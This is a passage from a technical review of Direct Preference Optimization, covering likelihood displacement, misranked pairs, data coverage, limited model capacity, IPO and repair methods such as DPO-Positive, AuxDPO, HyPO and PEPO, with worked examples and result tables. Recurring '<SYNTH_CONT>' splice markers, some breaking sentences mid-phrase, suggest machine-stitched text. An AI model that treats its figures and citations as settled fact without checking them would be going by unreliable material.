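| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.0% | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 75.6% | 90.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 81.2% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 85.7% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 83.8% | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% |

DPO lowered the share for three of the six models, although one drop was only 0.2 points. SFT on the same clean programs raised it for all six, so the examples themselves were useful. The share covers only programs that pass their tests, and the weakest models wrote few of those. Small differences therefore mean little, but Magicoder's five-point drop is harder to dismiss.

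### Wrong rankings usually stay wrong

When the reference model ranks the rejected response as more likely than the chosen one, DPO rarely reverses the order, even when it narrows the gap. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on human-labelled conversations. Training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss reached its lowest point, after which the models were overfitting.

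They also prove that if the reference model's log-probability is higher by $c$ for the rejected response than for the preferred one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 20, which is a difference of 0.1 per token in a 200-token response. The loss must then fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.127 before the order changes. If $c$ is 50, it must fall to 0.007.

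Misranking is a separate problem from displacement, because a pair can stay in the wrong order while its chosen response becomes more likely. But in both cases a lower loss is weak evidence of how often the model will write the chosen response. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two public models trained with DPO, ranked only 42 per cent of pairs correctly on one dataset. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfectly optimised versions would typically reach 99 per cent. Without an adjustment for length, these comparisons put longer responses at a disadvantage, but the models' adjusted figures were still only 53 to 54 per cent.

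### When displacement is harmless

Some researchers consider falling likelihoods a normal part of DPO. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and then use it as the reference. If that first stage works well, the reference model writes responses much like the chosen ones, and their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

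Any change to the model then lowers the average, even one that improves the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises this argument that DPO inevitably makes the chosen responses less likely.

Suppose a reference model has ten equally good ways to answer a question and gives each a probability of 0.10. After training, one answer has a probability of 0.37 and the other nine have 0.07 each. The average log-probability of the ten answers has dropped from −2.30 to −2.49, but the model's answers are as good as before.

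"Inevitably" is too strong, though. The argument doesn't apply when the chosen responses come from somewhere other than the reference distribution, and DPO raised their likelihood in some of Razin and colleagues' experiments. Displacement doesn't require the earlier round of SFT either, since they found similar falls in likelihood when they skipped it in the one-token experiments.

The reply is right that displacement can accompany real improvement. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4. For Llama, DPO made the chosen responses in the test set less likely on average. Yet scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, rose from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen. GPT-4o graded these conversations, and it is related to GPT-4 but not the same model.

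The code experiments show a similar contrast. When Yin and colleagues chose the most efficient program for each problem, DPO after SFT raised the share of working programs that were more efficient than a baseline in five of six models. They suggest that the chosen program may not be the most efficient one possible, so moving probability away from it can lead to a better one. There is less room to improve on a program that is already clean.

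Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The average score rises if the responses that gain probability outscore the ones that lose it. In the example where the average fell from 51 to 36, the other responses scored 30. If they had scored 80, the same shift in probability would have raised the average from 71 to 81. The average would have stayed the same if they had scored about 60, well below the chosen response's 90.

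### Repairs

The most common fix is to add the SFT loss on the chosen responses, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. This prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But Cho and colleagues note that with common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$), the SFT term pushes toward the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term, so training becomes mostly imitation. If $\alpha$ is too small, the SFT term has little effect. Adding it also doesn't guarantee a higher score. The CPO loss in the translation study included an SFT term, and chrF still fell by 13 points for translation into English. Yin and colleagues vary the balance during training, starting mostly with SFT and shifting toward DPO as the model becomes more confident. They report that this matched or beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO on their six coding tasks.

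DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the model only when a chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the model whose average score fell to 36 would have a loss of 0.739, higher than the starting value of 0.693, so training to lower the loss would not end there. But if the rejected response's probability fell further, from 0.001 to 0.00001, the loss would be 0.524 even with the chosen response's probability still at 0.10. Cho and colleagues make the general objection that a low enough probability for the rejected response can always outweigh the penalty.

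Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from pushing the rejected response down. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture,

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x),$$

which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response also keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ times its original probability, provided that the loss never rises during training. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a chosen response that starts at 0.30 cannot fall below 0.15. That still allows it to lose half its probability, and the proof does not cover the effects of other pairs.

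Other methods target the squeezing effect. Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so lowering their probability later does less damage. The resulting model was slightly worse at first than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69 per cent according to ChatGPT and 60 per cent according to Claude, neither of which had labelled the training pairs.

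In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the push on a rejected response as the model becomes less likely to write it. They also change the SFT stage and use mainly on-policy rejected responses. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that works with images and text.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | DPO | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
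| COCO image captions (CIDEr) | 128.8 | 136.5 | 136.9 | 142.6 |
| MMMU (accuracy) | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| MMBench (accuracy) | 84.9 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

Ordinary DPO didn't lower any of these scores, but it didn't change the MMBench score. Because the method changes several things at once, the table cannot show how much of the gain came from reducing squeezing.

Newer proposals take similar approaches. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens updates on rejected responses that are already very unlikely, and *ACPO* applies most of the update to the rejected response while keeping the chosen one's implicit reward fairly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of how far a model has moved from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches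 for small parameter changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of the gap between the two.

Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem and leaves the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. A developer would therefore have to discard at least 85 per cent of a dataset like this one, in which most pairs compared two refusals.

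Keeping the chosen responses likely does not necessarily make a model better. Yang and colleagues' method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below one, which weakens the push to make that response less likely. At 0.95, the model's perplexity on chosen test responses, which is lower when the model gives them higher probability, fell from 19.0 under DPO to 4.5. But MT-Bench scores did not improve at that setting. Llama scored 6.44, against 6.51 under DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both methods. Across all the settings they tried, 10 of 32 runs beat ordinary DPO. Their method did better in head-to-head comparisons, but the judge had instructions to favour answers close to the dataset's reference answer, which suits a method designed to keep such answers likely.

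## Can DPO's objective be met perfectly while the score falls?

Yes, a model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still score worse on the metric than it did before training, whatever optimiser the developer uses. One cause is that the preference pairs don't cover some responses, and the loss doesn't determine how likely those responses become. The other is that a model with limited capacity may be unable to represent the metric's preferences exactly, and its closest fit to the data may then favour the wrong response.

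### What the pairs leave open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with implicit rewards $r = (r_1, r_2, r_3)$. If $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, the loss on that pair depends only on $r_1 - r_2$, which equals $q \cdot r$ for the row $q = (1, -1, 0)$. Rafailov and colleagues stack the rows for all pairs into a matrix $Q$, so the loss on the whole dataset depends only on $Qr$. The null space of $Q$ is the set of vectors $u$ for which $Qu = 0$, and adding any of them to the implicit rewards leaves the loss unchanged. For real text the null space is enormous, because $Q$ has far more columns than rows. LLM-jp's dataset would give about 155,000 rows, but a column for every possible response to every prompt.

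The probabilities must still sum to one, so if $y_1$ and $y_2$ both become less likely, $y_3$ must become more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues give a case with two pairs, one in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$. Because the pairs conflict, the loss has its minimum at a finite gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose the metric scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ at 80 each and a third response at 10. Bradley–Terry labels should then split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too, whatever probability it gives the third response.

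| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average DPO loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 73 |
| First perfect fit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 80 |
| Second perfect fit | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 10.7 |

No policy has a lower loss than these three. The data contain no errors, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate the good policy from the terrible one.

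A lemma by Kim and colleagues makes the same point for any number of responses. Take any policy that minimises the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor, and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way at all. The result is still a minimiser. If $c$ is the total probability of the covered responses for a prompt, the average score is

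$$c\,\bar{m}_{\text{covered}} + (1-c)\,\bar{m}_{\text{uncovered}},$$

where each $\bar{m}$ is the average score within that group. If the pairs connect all the covered responses, a perfect fit determines $\bar{m}_{\text{covered}}$. It determines neither $c$ nor $\bar{m}_{\text{uncovered}}$, so a developer cannot infer the average score from the loss.

### How much coverage is enough?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state a condition that would rule this out. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Global coverage then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

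$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy the model could become. They prove that DPO needs this condition for a performance guarantee. With global coverage, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

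In their counterexample, the reference model can produce $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. The trained model's implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by the same small amount $e$. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum, but the total probability of $y_1$ and $y_2$ falls to $\exp(-e/\beta)$ and the rest goes to $y_3$. With $e = 0.1$, $y_3$ receives 18 per cent of the probability when $\beta = 0.5$ and 63 per cent when $\beta = 0.1$.

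Song and colleagues measure performance as the average reward minus the KL penalty. Here that measure falls to minus infinity because the reference model gave $y_3$ no probability. But the average metric score falls only if $y_3$ scores badly enough. A real language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the KL divergence would be finite.

However, the constant $C$ would be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model must give some of them a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$. If the trained model could in principle assign probability 1 to any of these, $C$ would have to be at least about $10^{470}$.

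Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the model's own responses. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. The reference model therefore needs to cover only the policies within that distance. The constant in this weaker condition can still be large, because a policy with a modest average divergence may make a few responses far more likely than the reference does.

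### Which solution does training find?

Training won't necessarily find a terrible solution just because one exists. In the three-response case, the reference model already minimises the loss, so training on both pairs together would leave the model where it started, with an average score of 73. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simplified model where responses do not affect one another, a gradient step does not change the probability of any response outside the data.

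Language models share parameters between responses, so training on one pair does change the probabilities of other responses. This can even be useful, as in this example adapted from Song and colleagues. Suppose a model describes three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. The data contain only one comparison, in which $y_2$ beats $y_3$. Training increases the weight on the first feature and decreases the weight on the second, which favours $y_1$ the most. The probabilities might move from one third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

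If the scores are 90, 60 and 30, the average rises from 60 to 77, mostly because of $y_1$, which was never in the data. If $y_1$ instead scores 10, the same training lowers the average from 33 to 24. The pair and the loss are the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether going further in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one leads to better responses.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a small experiment to see where the probability goes. Their model, a recurrent neural network, made three choices in a row with three options each, so there were 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then applied DPO to a single pair made from two of them, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. They also tested two related losses. All three methods tended to move a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few.

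The DPO results varied considerably between runs, and in one run at $\beta = 0.1$ the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. This variation would be expected if many solutions fit the data. But the sequences had no scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the average score would have risen or fallen. The data also contained only one preference, in one direction, so the loss had no finite minimum for training to reach.

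### How well the implicit reward generalises

In larger models, researchers can test the implicit reward on pairs not in the training data. A wrong ranking on a new pair means training increased the odds of the worse response over the better one. These tests give some evidence about what DPO does to responses the training data doesn't cover, but they don't measure how much total probability moves to those responses.

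Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a standard explicit reward model. They trained both on the same preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model doing better in 52 per cent of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it did better in more than 90 per cent. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most.

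Lin and colleagues also tested the case closest to missing coverage, in which the prompts came from the same source but a different model wrote the responses. The explicit reward model again did better. When they used each reward to label new pairs for further DPO, the explicit one produced a model with an AlpacaEval win rate of 13.9 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for the implicit one. The model had started at 5.9 per cent, so weaker generalisation made the improvement smaller but did not lower the score.

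In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme failure. They gave four small models prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four fixed ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. After training, the implicit reward ranked these responses perfectly but ranked paraphrases of them correctly only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Explicit reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly.

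The two rewards differ because they depend on the text in different ways. An explicit reward model scores the hidden representation of a whole response, which is similar for responses with similar meanings. DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-probability ratios of particular tokens, so making one phrase more likely can make a synonym in the same position less likely. A metric that rewards agreement would score the paraphrases highly, but fitting the pairs perfectly lowered their probability relative to the disagreeing responses.

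Ordinary preference data produced a milder version of this result. Razin and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, and the implicit reward generally did worse than the explicit one on paraphrased and translated responses. It did as well or better on maths and code, which were new subjects. This suggests that changes in wording weaken the implicit reward more than unfamiliar material does. However, Lin and colleagues also found it weaker on most of their other datasets, which covered chat, question answering and summarisation.

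Razin and colleagues also show that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to write correct ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer correct Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly but could not generate any correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

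A model can provably rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of the correct answers grows by a factor of no more than $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the correct answers started with a probability of one in a trillion, they could still be as rare as one in 45 million. In this example the score fails to rise, but it doesn't fall.

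### When the model cannot express the preferences

Full coverage would not be enough if the model lacked the capacity to match the preferences. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse what DPO does in that case. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can produce by changing its parameters. The best fit is

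$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(m(x,y)-m(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons in the data between $y$ and $y'$ for prompt $x$. The term $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the true probability that $y$ wins and the probability the model implies. If the metric's scores are in $\mathcal{R}$, up to a constant for each prompt, the model can match every probability. Otherwise it cannot match them all, and pairs that are compared more often get more weight.

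Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has only one adjustable parameter, $t$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. It starts at $t = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising $t$ favours the first response over the third but also over the second. Lowering it favours the second response over both others.

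The second response should beat the first, and the third by even more, so these two comparisons push $t$ down. But the first response should beat the third, which pushes $t$ up. No value of $t$ satisfies all three comparisons. The next table gives the exact minimum of the loss at $\beta = 2$, with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Share of comparisons (1 v 3 : 1 v 2 : 2 v 3) | Best-fitting $t$ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
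|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 100 : 1 : 1 | 0.46 | 0.49, 0.20, 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Almost entirely 1 v 3 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 |

The average rises when all pairs are compared equally often, but falls once the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the table's results are already for unlimited data.

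At $t = 0.5$, the best response has become less likely and a worse one more likely, even though the best response is usually labelled the winner. This goes further than likelihood displacement, because the odds of the best response relative to the second-best have also fallen.

Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would avoid the fall, even with this very limited policy. It maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. The starting policy has no penalty, so its value on this objective is its average reward. The trained policy's value must be at least as high, and since the penalty is never negative, its average reward must be too. In this example, reinforcement learning would choose $t \approx -0.33$ and raise the average to 1.13.

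The example also shows why coverage alone is not enough. The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, which meets the global coverage condition with $C = 3$. The proof by Song and colleagues still holds, because its guarantee also requires the implicit reward to be accurate, and this one-parameter model cannot meet that requirement.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise shows that DPO can do strictly worse than reinforcement learning when the policy is too limited, and that better methods of sampling pairs may not close the gap. But DPO can do better when the policy is flexible enough and the separate reward model is too limited, because reinforcement learning then optimises the wrong reward.

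### How far does the example apply?

A model with one parameter and three responses is much simpler than a language model, and the size of the fall depends on details of the example. Even when almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the average never drops below about 0.845. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best fit is $t = 10$, which gives the first response nearly all the probability and returns the average almost exactly to 1. At $\beta = 20$ the model barely changes and the average is 0.98.

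The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues approximates the set of possible implicit rewards near the starting model by a flat surface. The error is small only if the trained model stays close to its starting point, so the analysis is most accurate when $\beta$ is large. Staying close also limits how far the score can fall. For a neural network trained with $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation may be poor. The three-response example doesn't need this approximation, because its implicit-reward gaps are exactly proportional to $t$.

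Large models may also have enough capacity to fit all the pairs in an ordinary dataset. A conflict like the one in the example then has less effect on the training loss, and the more serious problem is how the model generalises to responses it hasn't seen. Limited capacity matters more when developers train only a few layers or a small set of added parameters, such as a low-rank adapter.

Real datasets rarely compare the same responses thousands of times, so the closest practical equivalent of the example would be an imbalance between kinds of comparison. Suppose most pairs compare a mediocre answer with a terrible one, and few compare an excellent answer with a mediocre one. A limited model might then learn features of mediocre answers that excellent answers lack. Gopalan and colleagues describe no experiment that tests this directly in a language model.

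### Correcting for limited capacity

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of every response in the training pairs. These extra numbers can absorb the part of the metric's preferences that the model cannot express, so that the model's own parameters don't have to distort themselves to fit it. Without some restriction, however, the extra numbers could fit all the labels and leave the model with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires

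$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The condition means that adding $\delta$ to the reward would not change, to a first approximation, the policy that reinforcement learning would choose. In the three-response example it reduces to $\delta_1 = \delta_2$, so these two terms cancel in comparisons between the first and second responses, and the true reward gap of −1 alone determines $t$. With $\beta = 2$, $t = -0.25$. Setting $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to 1.5 and $\delta_3$ to 0 then makes the other two comparisons also fit exactly.

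The average reward rises to 1.09, regardless of the proportions of the comparisons. The exact reinforcement learning solution would reach 1.13, and the difference comes from the approximation. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the exact condition with a penalty calculated on each batch of data.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs made from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, each with a correct answer chosen over an incorrect one. They used 80 per cent of the questions for training and tested the model on the rest by having it generate answers. They used correctness both to label the pairs and to judge the results. In a separate run they trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels have no direct connection to the test.

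| Training pairs | Before training | After DPO | After AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary DPO raised the overall score in both cases, so these results do not demonstrate the fall that the theory allows. But after training on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history (from 38.1 to 32.6 per cent) and law (from 27.3 to 23.6 per cent), while AuxDPO raised accuracy in both. DPO's falls could be due to a poor match between the training data and these subjects rather than a lack of capacity.

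In a separate experiment, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained and measured how often it gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This accuracy generally improved as they trained more of the model. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited capacity were part of the problem. However, ranking existing responses is a weak test of the responses a model would write.

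### Protecting against missing coverage

Song and colleagues address missing coverage by restoring the KL penalty. Their method, HyPO, combines the DPO loss on the existing pairs with a KL penalty computed on responses that the model writes during training, which need no labels. In the second perfect fit, where $y_3$ had a probability of 0.99, the penalty would grow as $y_3$'s probability rose further above the reference model's.

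They tested HyPO on summarisation, using human-labelled pairs and two models from 2023. A reward model trained on the same preferences scored the results.

| Model | Method | Reward-model score | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 0.16 | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 0.37 | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 2.43 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 2.51 | 50.5% | 49.0 |

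HyPO stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did and won more comparisons. For the larger model, the reward-model score improved by less than the variation between runs. Song and colleagues do not report the starting models' scores, so we cannot tell from the results whether DPO lowered them.

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the reference model, including toward better responses. PEPO, the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), instead avoids responses on which several models disagree. It divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains an adapter on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. When generating text, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the models assigns it, after an adjustment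 for each prompt.

Suppose two models both give $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.3 each. One gives the remaining 0.4 to an uncovered response $y_3$, and the other gives it to a different uncovered response $y_4$. Taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each response leaves 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, which rescales to 0.5 each for $y_1$ and $y_2$. If both models had moved the 0.4 to $y_3$, taking the lower probability would not have removed it.

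Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy $\pi^*$ whose responses the data cover well. The required coverage is measured by

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training responses. Unlike global coverage, this doesn't require the data to include responses that $\pi^*$ would never write. If the starting model wrote the training responses, then taking $\pi^*$ to be the starting model gives $C^* = 1$. The theorem then limits how far the average can fall below its starting value. Off-policy pairs offer less protection, because they may not cover what the starting model writes.

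Two methods from 2024 already had similar guarantees. One replaces the KL divergence with a chi-squared version, and the other adds an SFT loss to DPO. Both need information about the distribution that produced the data, which developers often lack when the responses come from several outside models. PEPO doesn't need this information, but its proof applies only when the model can adjust every response separately. The amount of data the proof requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the proof gives no useful numerical guarantee for ordinary text.

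PEPO works better in practice than that requirement would suggest. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting versions on AlpacaEval 2, a different test from the one used to label the pairs. At each method's best point in training, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons for a Llama model, against 70.7 per cent for the chi-squared method and 69.7 per cent for DPO plus SFT. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 per cent. However, PEPO runs several models to generate each response, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

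PEPO's guarantee also doesn't cover models with limited capacity. The two earlier methods can handle models that share parameters between responses, but their proofs assume that the model can represent the ideal policy. Barla and colleagues list removing that assumption as an open problem, along with extending their guarantee to models that share parameters.

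## Why can further training lower the score?

A model can score badly even at a minimum of the DPO loss, but when a metric labels the pairs, the loss usually has no minimum. The higher-scoring response is always the chosen one, even if it leads by a fraction of a point, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows. Further training can therefore keep moving the model away from the reference model, and a held-out score that rose early can fall later.

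### Labels without randomness

As shown earlier, the derivative of the expected DPO loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, where $d$ is the implicit-reward gap between two responses and $p$ is the probability that the first one wins. If either response can win, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. A metric that always prefers the higher score makes $p$ equal to 1 for the better response, and the derivative becomes $-\sigma(-d)$, which is negative at every finite gap. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the same derivative in terms of the gap in log-ratios, $\Delta = d/\beta$:

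$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats. The ideal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

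Human labels can have the same effect in a small dataset. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80 per cent of the time. A dataset with one comparison shows one response winning every time, and even three independent comparisons all agree 52 per cent of the time. Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

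In practice, $\beta$ still affects how quickly the gap grows. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser down but cannot change where training ends up. Suppose training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The update on that pair then has 1.3 per cent of its original strength at $\beta = 0.5$, 54 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$.

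Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses can lower the average score if some of the probability the rejected response loses goes to worse responses. Suppose a metric scores three responses 90, 88 and 40, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the only training pair compares the first two. The average score is 74.2. If training removes the 88-point response and all its probability goes to the 90-point one, the average rises to just 75. If the other two responses share that probability equally, the average falls to 65. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from NVIDIA, describes the same problem. It says that DPO ignores the difference in quality between the two responses, so it overfits and "unlearns" good responses that were rejected.

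In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) show how the damage can appear late in training. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first. As training continued, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and the two unseen responses became more likely. If the unseen responses had scored worse than the chosen ones, the average score could also have risen and then fallen.

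### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's endless push with a fixed target. For one pair, its loss is

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the gap in log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises if the gap grows beyond that. For two responses that start out equally likely, the ideal probability of the chosen one is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$.

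| $\beta$ | Chosen response under DPO | Chosen response under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.525 |

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), a machine translation study, uses an IPO-type loss because it suits labels that never vary. The study also adds an SFT term.

IPO trains the model to increase the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by the same amount for every pair, so a 2-point difference in score counts as much as a 50-point one. Because this increase is measured from the reference model, a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the rejected response higher, as Chen and colleagues show. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target increase is 5, so if the reference model's log-probability was higher by 20 for the rejected response, it is still higher by 15 after perfect training.

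Adding comparisons that agree with the existing ones can shrink the gap IPO learns between responses. Fisch and colleagues consider three responses in which the third beats the second and the second beats the first. With a target gap of 5 for each pair, the third response ends up 10 above the first. If the data also include the third beating the first, that pair has a target of 5 too, and the best fit to all three targets puts the third response only 6.7 above the first.

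*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the broader objection that IPO controls the ratio within each pair but not the model's overall distance from the reference. Responses outside the pairs can still gain probability, as they can under DPO.

### Scores that rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues measured what happens as preference training moves a model further from its reference. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. After SFT, they trained each model for one pass over the pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. SLiC uses a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \beta\Delta)$, so a pair stops affecting training once its implicit-reward gap, $\beta\Delta$, reaches 1.

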